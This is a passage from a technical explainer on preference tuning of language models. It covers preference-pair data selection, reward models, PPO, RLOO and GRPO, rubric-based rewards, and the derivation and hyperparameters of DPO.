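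The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, another open model, applied the idea to reasoning. Lambert says they independently arrived at the same pairing, with Qwen3 32B's answers as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected. The Olmo team had found that further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made its model worse, and few other models had openly available reasoning to include in a judged pool. DPO on the new pairs raised the 7B model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, from 69.6 to 74.6, and on the LiveCodeBench coding test from 67.8 to 75.1. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9. These results support the value of a large gap between chosen and rejected answers, but they don't show that weak chosen answers are enough, because Qwen3 32B is a strong model.

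Training on the same data can also fail for reasons unrelated to the answers. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the data to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. DPO initially made the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint, though the same recipe caused no such drop in an ordinary dense model. The developers then switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, which they had configured for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. DPO then improved the answers without damaging reasoning.

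### When style gives away the label

The proof for logistic regression draws its teachers at random, but two real language models can differ in consistent habits as well as in quality. Curci and colleagues argue that these habits can drown out the useful signal. Let p be the share of a model's answers with some stylistic feature, such as bullet points. If the same two models supply every pair, someone who sees only that feature can guess which answer is the chosen one with an accuracy of

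1/2 + 1/2 × |p_chosen − p_rejected|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same imbalance. The problem can also exist when the overall figures match. For example, the larger model might use more bullet points than the smaller one in maths answers and fewer in coding answers, so the feature still predicts the label within each subject. In a varied pool of models with a good judge, a model that often uses bullet points wins some comparisons and loses others, so the feature predicts the label less well.

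Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from the judged OLMo 2 dataset but replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised a 1B OLMo 2 SFT model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. When Qwen3 4B supplied the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. Models trained on such data became much better at telling chosen from rejected answers than models trained on judged data, but did worse on the benchmarks.

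Length can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of OLMo 2 models gave poor results even though their answers were almost the same length. For one such pair, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on formatting alone, using features such as bold text and hash marks in maths answers. It scored a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, it did so essentially every time.

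Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models tested. Gemma 2 2B's gain, for example, rose from 0.8 points to 2.0. The results remained well below those from judged data.

This evidence is a serious warning against relying on a single pair of models, but it doesn't refute delta learning. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so their evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect. They also didn't test the pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues. Most of the models they tuned were released chat models, for which Geng and colleagues' own gains were small too. A developer considering a single pair should first check how well length and formatting predict the label. If they predict it easily, adding more models or a judge is safer. For its non-reasoning model, the Olmo team combined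 delta-learning pairs with judged pairs and found them complementary.

### How many pairs, and which ones

A preference dataset that is too large can make the model worse, even if every pair in it is sound. The Olmo team found that stopping early was important, so it trained for one epoch and tuned the size of the dataset along with the learning rate.

Some prompts also teach more than others. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, suggest choosing prompts by *preference variance*. For each prompt, they sample five answers from the starting model, score them with a reward model and use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the probability that each answer would beat each other one. The preference variance is the variance of those probabilities:

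PVar(x) = average of (P(yᵢ beats yⱼ) − 1/2)² over all pairs of answers

If a prompt has two answers whose scores differ by 0.2, the better one wins 55% of the time and the variance is about 0.002. If the scores differ by 2, it wins 88% of the time and the variance is about 0.145, out of a maximum of 0.25. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" is likely to have a low variance because most answers will be similar, while a question about hacking a computer could have a higher one because answers could range from a refusal to full instructions.

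Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance under the current policy. A prompt with near-zero variance can therefore change the model only slightly. High variance doesn't guarantee a useful update, since a bad label can also produce a large one.

In their experiments, the half of the prompts with the highest variance usually worked best, but often by a small margin. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts, the top half gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 34.9% for a random half and 34.8% for the bottom half. With Mistral 7B, the top half beat the random half by only 0.2 points on UltraFeedback prompts but by 3.4 points on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models.

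The paper's most striking claim is that the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts worked better than the full set, with a length-controlled win rate of 34.3% compared with 32.5%. Without the length adjustment, the win rates were closer, at 37.0% and 36.4%. The paper doesn't compare the top 10% with a random 10%, so a smaller dataset may explain some of the benefit. It also describes the labels as human annotations, although GPT-4 supplied them. The result is still a good reason to try a small subset before paying for more labels. The saving is mainly in labelling, because the developer still has to generate and score several answers to every candidate prompt.

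### What data each method needs

Not every method starts from preference pairs, so it helps to choose the method before paying for labels.

| Method | Data the developer needs |
|---|---|
| RLHF | Preference pairs to train the reward model, then prompts for reinforcement learning |
| DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and the direct version of SLiC-HF | Preference pairs |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad |
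| Rejection sampling | Prompts and a reward model or other scorer |
| Online DPO | Prompts and a reward model or judge model |

Preference pairs are the most flexible form of data. A developer can use them to train a reward model, or split each pair into a good answer and a bad one for KTO. Turning single ratings into pairs is harder, because a user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down has usually seen only one answer. Prompts with a scorer let the developer keep producing new pairs as the model changes, but any bias in the scorer will affect those pairs.

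## Tuning with a reward model and reinforcement learning

In RLHF, the policy never trains directly on the preference pairs. InstructGPT's reward model learned from ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, and the policy then trained on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a different last layer. The original layer produces a probability for every possible next token, while the new one produces a single number, the score r. For each preference pair, the loss is

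loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer wins. If the warm reply to the nervous speaker scores 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, so the reward model predicts a 69% chance that a rater prefers the warm reply. The loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the warm reply and 1.17 if the rater chose the blunt one.

Each update pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite of the labeled preference. That probability is 0.31 when the gap is 0.8 and 0.05 when the gap is 3. Pairs whose labels the model already predicts confidently therefore have little effect, but a mislabeled pair has a large effect if the model confidently predicts the correct label.

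InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of nine answers makes 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting and took less compute, since the model only had to process each answer once.

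"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a larger reward model was sometimes unstable. To test whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular people, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

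### Rewarding good answers and penalizing drift

The policy then trains to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over prompts and the policy's own answers. The penalty is there because the reward is, as Lambert puts it, at best a proxy for what people want. According to Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, optimizing the score without a penalty makes the text less coherent. The objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point for DPO, but Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that calculating it requires knowing all the possible answers. RLHF works towards it from samples instead.

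For a single sampled answer, the developer can subtract the penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The average log-ratio over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, so maximizing the average R is the same as maximizing the objective above. An answer with a log-ratio of 3 is about 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. If it scores 2.0 and beta is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the penalized reward is 1.7. Another answer with a score of 1.8 and a log-ratio of 0.5 has a slightly higher penalized reward, 1.75. Lowering beta to 0.01 reverses the order.

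### One training step

A training step for the nervous speaker's prompt might go like this:

1. The policy samples an answer.
2. The reward model gives the finished answer a score of 2.0.
3. The training program compares the answer's probability under the policy and the reference model, and subtracts the drift penalty of 0.3. This leaves 1.7.
4. It then subtracts a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward that the policy usually gets on this prompt. If the baseline is 1.2, the answer's *advantage* is 0.5.
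5. The advantage is positive, so the update makes the answer more probable. A negative advantage would make it less probable.

In practice, the program does this for a large batch of prompts at once, then samples new answers from the updated policy.

SFT and DPO don't need reinforcement learning because their training answers are fixed. The loss depends smoothly on the probabilities the model gives those answers, so software can calculate how each weight affects it. In RLHF, the score depends on text the policy has just sampled, and the gradient can't pass through the discrete choice of each token. A small change to a weight might raise a token's probability from 30% to 31%, but the token already in the answer stays the same, and so does the score.

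*Policy gradient* methods estimate it from the samples instead. The average reward is the sum of every possible answer's probability times its reward, and calculus turns its gradient into

average of [R(x, y) × gradient of log π(y | x)]

over answers drawn from the policy. The log-probability does depend smoothly on the weights, so software can calculate this for any sample. The simplest algorithm based on this formula, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

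The estimate is very noisy without a baseline. If the policy writes the warm reply 60% of the time and the blunt one 40%, and their rewards are 1.7 and 0.7, an update on either reply alone makes that reply more probable, because both rewards are positive. The policy shifts toward the warm reply only on average over many samples. Subtracting the average reward of 1.3 gives advantages of 0.4 and −0.6, so even a single sample moves the policy in the right direction. The baseline doesn't bias the estimate, because probabilities sum to one and its effects on the different answers cancel on average.

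### PPO's value model and clipping

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, gets its baseline from another neural network. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, where an agent takes many actions in a row. For a language model, each token counts as an action. Each token has its own drift penalty, but the reward model's score is given only at the end of the answer.

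The *value model*, or critic, predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. For example, it might predict 1.2 partway through an answer and 0.8 after the next token, and the finished answer might earn 1.7. Ignoring the drift penalties, that token's advantage is −0.4 if calculated as the change in the prediction, or +0.5 if calculated as the final reward minus the earlier prediction. PPO usually blends the two using a setting called lambda. When lambda is zero, PPO uses only the change in the prediction, which is less noisy but wrong whenever the value model is wrong. When lambda is one, it uses only the final reward minus the earlier prediction.

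PPO also reuses each batch of answers for several updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them, so PPO tracks how much each token's probability has changed:

ratio = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

objective = min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the token's advantage, and Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2 for ε. For a token that had a 10% probability when the policy sampled it, the objective stops increasing once the probability rises above 12% if the advantage is positive, or falls below 8% if it is negative. If an update has moved the probability the wrong way, for example down to 7% despite a positive advantage, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still raises the probability.

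Clipping compares the policy with the recent copy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the frozen reference model. A policy can therefore stay within the clipping range at every step and still drift far from the reference model over thousands of steps.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. PPO with clipping averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, largely because it failed very badly on one task. The networks were tiny and trained from scratch, so the result is weak evidence of how much clipping matters for a language model that can already write well.

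### InstructGPT's results

InstructGPT is the usual reference point for this procedure. Contractors preferred its 175-billion-parameter version to the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions, the figure was 71%.

Those comparisons reflect the benefits of both SFT and RLHF. InstructGPT beat its own SFT model about 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what RLHF added. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The evidence for other languages is much weaker, since more than 96% of the data was in English.

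On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But RLHF initially made the model worse at several older tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Increasing beta didn't fully fix this and significantly lowered the reward. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning worked better, and InstructGPT is the version trained this way. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

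One of InstructGPT's failures shows how labelling instructions can affect the policy. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it gave a long answer about why nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The contractors may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference.

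### Replacing the value model with more samples

PPO's value model takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that language models don't need one. A robot controller starts with random weights, so its gradients are noisy and a bad update can ruin it, but a language model after SFT already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. They also see little point in estimating the value of unfinished answers, since the reward model scores only finished ones.

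They tested this by changing PPO one part at a time on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward was highest with lambda at one, where PPO relies least on the value model's predictions, and fell steadily as lambda decreased. Removing clipping, which had affected less than 5% of the loss terms on average, did no harm.

*REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline for each one. If four answers have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best one has a baseline of (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2, so its advantage is 4 − 2 = 2. The four advantages are −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. RLOO treats the whole answer as one action, so every token gets the same advantage.

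Ahmadian and colleagues compared these algorithms on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against reference answers from each dataset.

| Algorithm | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
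| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The 32-point gap between PPO and RLOO on Llama probably overstates RLOO's advantage. The PPO model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, so the PPO run may have gone badly. GPT-4's bias toward longer answers would also widen the gap. The 10-point gap on summaries is more believable. These results are a good reason to try the simpler algorithm, RLOO, first, but InstructGPT is evidence that PPO can work well when tuned carefully.

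*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12, so GRPO's advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 produce the same advantages in GRPO, whereas RLOO's would shrink to between −0.2 and 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps prompts with a wide range of scores from dominating the update. But it also makes GRPO treat small differences, which could easily be noise in the reward model, as if they were large.

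If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that such a group contributes to the gradient only through the KL term. These groups are common when the reward is pass or fail, so the paper's training program collects samples with nonzero advantages until there are enough for a full batch. The problem is also a practical reason to start from an SFT checkpoint whose answers vary.

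GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but usually puts the KL penalty directly in the objective instead of subtracting it from each reward. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers to each question and updated the policy only once before sampling again. Clipping has no effect in that case because the new and old probabilities are still equal when the gradient is calculated.

GRPO removes the value model, and its scores can come from any source, including a reward model. Its close association with RLVR sometimes leads people to assume that it removes the reward model. DeepSeekMath used GRPO with a learned reward model, although that model's training labels recorded whether answers were correct rather than which ones people preferred.

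### Judges that reason before scoring

None of these algorithms can correct a bad score. A reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, which is one cause of reward over-optimization. The reward model can be retrained on newer answers, and Ouyang and colleagues collected some new comparisons from their PPO models for this purpose. *DeepSeekMath* tested an automated version, retraining the reward model on the latest policy's answers mixed with 10% older data. Two rounds improved the results, with most of the gain in the first.

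Another approach changes the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model outputs a number with no explanation. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score or picking the better response. Several groups in 2025 and 2026 used reinforcement learning to train these models so that their reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Writing the assessment makes each score take more time and compute, which adds up because RLHF needs many scores.

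### Scoring with rubrics

A *rubric* replaces the overall judgement with a list of criteria, often written for one prompt. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, a judge model marks each criterion as pass or fail, and the reward is the fraction that passed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a more general version in which each criterion has a weight. The rubric score then replaces r in the usual objective, with the same KL penalty.

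Here is a possible rubric for the nervous speaker's question, applied to the warm and blunt replies from the earlier preference record:

| Criterion | Weight | Warm reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Acknowledges the stress | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Suggests practising the talk | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Recommends sleep | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Uses fewer than 20 words | 1 | Fail | Pass |

Both replies pass three of the four criteria, so with equal weights each gets a reward of 0.75. With the weights in the table, the warm reply gets 7/8, or 0.875, and the blunt one gets 5/8, or 0.625. The developer can see why one reply scored higher and change the weights if the reason seems wrong.

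A language model can write the rubrics too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model the question and a reference answer, and tells it to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. The essential criteria cover facts and safety checks that an answer can't omit, while style is optional.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticize adding up points. Answers with very different faults can have the same total, as the two replies do under equal weights. Fixed weights also ignore how well a criterion separates the current answers. If every answer now recommends sleep, that criterion adds the same two points to each and no longer helps to rank them. A longer rubric also requires more calls to the judge. They instead use a statistical model from educational testing to estimate an answer's overall quality from its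 pattern of passes and fails. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy, their method scored an average of 1.7 points higher than standard GRPO across four sets of tasks.

Early evidence suggests that rubric rewards improve a policy, but some of it is weak. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment on 402 instruction-following prompts, each with about seven criteria written by experts. The average rubric score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Answers also became a third shorter, so the gain didn't come from padding. However, the developers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it was.

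Rubrics are particularly useful where no program can check the answer, but they can also help with maths. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses them to penalize faulty reasoning steps in solutions that pass a check of the final answer.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, combine rubrics with a judge that reasons. They train two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write a rubric for each prompt and the other to work through the criteria and choose between two answers. Both models start with SFT, then alternate reinforcement learning, with one held fixed while the other trains. The main reward is 1 if the judge's final choice matches the label in the preference dataset and 0 otherwise, so training favors rubrics that lead the judge to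 the recorded preference.

To train a policy with this system, Xu and colleagues first generate a reference answer by having the policy pick its most probable token at every step. They then sample several other answers, and the judge compares each with the reference answer twice, in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it loses both.

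They report an average gain of 4.7% on nine reward-modelling benchmarks and better policies. But the criteria can make the judge seem more objective than it is. Its training still treats the dataset's labels as correct, so if the original raters preferred long answers, the rubric writer can earn rewards by listing "thorough" as a criterion.

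## Tuning directly on preference pairs with DPO

RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that maximizes its objective. DPO avoids this search because a short formula gives the exact optimal policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, so developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs.

### Solving the RLHF objective

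For a single prompt x, RLHF maximizes

average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

over answers y drawn from the policy π. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization:

average of [log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

average of log(π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)])

This would be a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution. It isn't, because its values don't sum to one. Let Z(x) be their sum over all possible answers:

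Z(x) = sum over y of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the reference model, the reward and beta, so changing the policy doesn't affect it. The KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*.

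The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here is an example with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, beta = 1 | Best policy, beta = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

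With beta at 1, the unscaled values are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. They sum to 2.79, and dividing each by 2.79 gives the probabilities in the table. Doubling beta halves the exponents, which keeps the policy closer to the reference.

The best policy for beta = 1 has an average reward of 1.35 and a drift penalty of 0.32, so its objective is 1.03. A policy that always gives answer C has an average reward of 2, but its penalty is 1.61, so its objective is only 0.39. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives an objective of 0.7.

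For a real language model, nobody can calculate Z(x). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of just ten tokens.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π\* and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

In the three-answer example with beta at 1, answer C has a log-ratio of log(0.529 / 0.2) = 0.97 and answer A has one of log(0.179 / 0.5) = −1.03. The log-ratios differ by 2, just as the original rewards of 2 and 0 do. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, to each log-ratio recovers the rewards. With beta at 2, the log-ratios are 0.57 and −0.43, and multiplying their difference of 1 by beta gives 2 again.

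The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so β × log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(β × log(π\*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β × log(π\*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

The sum over all possible answers cancels out, leaving an expression that depends only on the probabilities of the two answers in the pair, which are easy to calculate.

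DPO replaces π\* in this formula with the policy being trained. The quantity β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the policy's *implicit reward*, a reward for which the current policy would already be the exact solution to RLHF's objective. Training adjusts the policy until its implicit reward predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. RLHF fits its reward model in the same way, but DPO doesn't need reinforcement learning to find a policy afterwards, because the fitted model is the policy.

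Writing the reward this way doesn't restrict which preferences the method can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, any reward equals some policy's implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term doesn't affect the Bradley-Terry predictions or the best policy. But the proof concerns ideal solutions, and the equivalence with RLHF can fail in practice, for instance when the pairs cover few of the answers the policy might write.

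### The loss and its gradient

The DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards in place of scores. It has no separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model.

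Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 1 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − (−3)) = 0.4. The sigmoid of 0.4 is about 0.60, so the loss is 0.513. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was zero and the loss was log 2, or 0.693.

The gradient of the loss is

−β × w × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)]

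where w = sigmoid(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen)

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the part in square brackets makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The weight w is the probability of the wrong ordering, as in reward model training. It starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.40 in the example. If the policy had moved the wrong way, with log-ratios of −3 for the chosen answer and +1 for the rejected one, w would be 0.60. Beta scales the whole update.

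The reference model is frozen, so it has no gradient and affects the update only through w. Without w, training would keep pushing the two answers apart at full strength no matter how far the policy had already moved. Rafailov and colleagues tested a similar method, *unlikelihood* training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. When they asked the resulting model to summarize Reddit posts, it repeated the word "when" over and over.

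The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −2 and −6 give the same loss as +1 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen answer has become less probable, which does happen in real training.

### Running a training step

A training step needs four log-probabilities for each pair. They might look like this for the example above:

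| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy | −119 | −93 |
| Reference model | −120 | −90 |
| Log-ratio | +1 | −3 |

The rejected answer is still far more probable than the chosen one, perhaps because it is shorter. But the loss counts the pair as correctly ordered because it compares how much each probability has changed since training began. So good accuracy on the training pairs doesn't mean the policy would write the chosen answer more often than the rejected one.

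The training program does the following for each batch:

1. It places each answer after its prompt, using the chat template.
2. It runs the policy on both texts and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
3. It gets the same two totals for the reference model.
4. It calculates the loss and updates the policy.

The DPO training loop does not generate text. The reference model never changes, so the developer can calculate its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and then remove it from memory. Lambert says this cuts peak memory use by half. The developer has to recalculate the stored log-probabilities if the chat template or maximum length changes.

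When the policy and reference model start out identical, the first logged loss should be 0.693 for any dataset and any beta. If it is clearly different, the developer has probably loaded the wrong reference checkpoint or formatted the text differently for the two models.

Lambert recommends watching five quantities:

- the loss
- the accuracy, meaning the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward
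- the margin between the two implicit rewards
- the average implicit reward of the chosen answers
- the average implicit reward of the rejected answers

The example pair has implicit rewards of 0.1 and −0.3. Logging the two rewards separately shows whether the margin is growing because chosen answers are becoming more probable or only because rejected ones are becoming less probable. Lambert mainly checks that the margin grows without the model's sampled answers collapsing, so the developer also has to read some of those answers during training.

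In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026), SFT of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model took 24 hours on four A100 GPUs, and DPO took 6. The paper estimates that RLVR would have taken about 344 hours. RLHF would take a different amount of time, but like RLVR, it has to generate answers throughout training.

### Choosing the learning rate, beta and number of epochs

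DPO usually needs a very low learning rate. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which tests versions of DPO that also use numerical ratings, describes a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 0.1 as standard choices. Rafailov and colleagues used the same values by default, with a batch size of 64, and increased the learning rate gradually over the first 150 steps.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) trained models on maths questions, with human-written questions as the chosen answers and model-written ones as the rejected answers. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to recognize paraphrases. *WildTrace* (2026) ran DPO on the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct.

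| Source | Learning rate | Beta |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 (0.5 for summaries) |
| *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, maths | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction* | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 |
| *WildTrace* | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |
| *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity* | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |

The beta of 5 is probably on a different scale from the others. Some versions of DPO, including the one used for several open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), average the log-ratio over an answer's tokens instead of summing it. For 200-token answers, a beta of 5 applied to the average is equivalent to a beta of 0.025 applied to the sum. Before copying a published value, a developer should check which version of the loss it was used with.

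DPO usually runs for one epoch. The maths run, *WildTrace* and the Llama run all used one, as did *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which followed Ai2's recipe for OLMo 2 1B. DPO learning rates are much lower than those for SFT. The SFT rate was 80 times the DPO rate in *WildTrace* and 12 times the DPO rate in the Llama and OLMo 2 runs.

Small changes to DPO's training settings can matter. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* trained models to give feedback on essays. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a beta of 0.2 and two epochs, training was unstable and the models produced malformed output. The researchers then halved the learning rate and trained for one epoch. Because they changed both settings together, it isn't clear which one caused the problem.

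*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) studied these choices more systematically, using a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes from the same family. The best learning rate varied with model size, and the best settings for one dataset didn't carry over to another. Mahadik found that a developer can use intermediate checkpoints to identify unpromising runs with little compute and stop them before they finish. The developer has to compare the checkpoints on benchmarks or sampled answers, because the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those with the best benchmark results.

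### Beta also changes the speed of training

In *Lecture 6*, Lambert says beta plays the same role in DPO as in RLHF. With a large beta the policy barely moves, and with a small one it can drift too far. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in a language model that edits molecules, where a larger beta led to smaller edits at a fixed learning rate. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction* claims nearly the opposite, that a small beta weakens the preference signal and a large one can make updates too aggressive. Its results differed only modestly across values of beta, so they don't strongly support that claim.

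*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows how both accounts can be partly right. Beta determines how far apart the log-ratios must be for a given level of confidence. To predict the chosen answer with 88% probability, beta times the log-ratio gap must equal 2, so the gap must be 20 when beta is 0.1 and 200 when beta is 0.01. This is why a small beta permits more drift. But beta also multiplies the gradient, so a small beta makes each update smaller, and a run with a very small beta may end before the policy has changed much.

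To measure the effect, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At the first step, the size of the gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of beta. By the end of training, the policy had drifted furthest from the reference model at an intermediate beta. The KL divergence per token was 0.83 with a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 with a beta of 0.01, and the policy stayed close to the reference model when beta was much smaller than 0.002.

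A simple model explains this shape. Let Δ be the gap between the two log-ratios, and suppose a pair stops affecting the policy once its gradient with respect to Δ falls below some threshold τ. The gap at which this happens is

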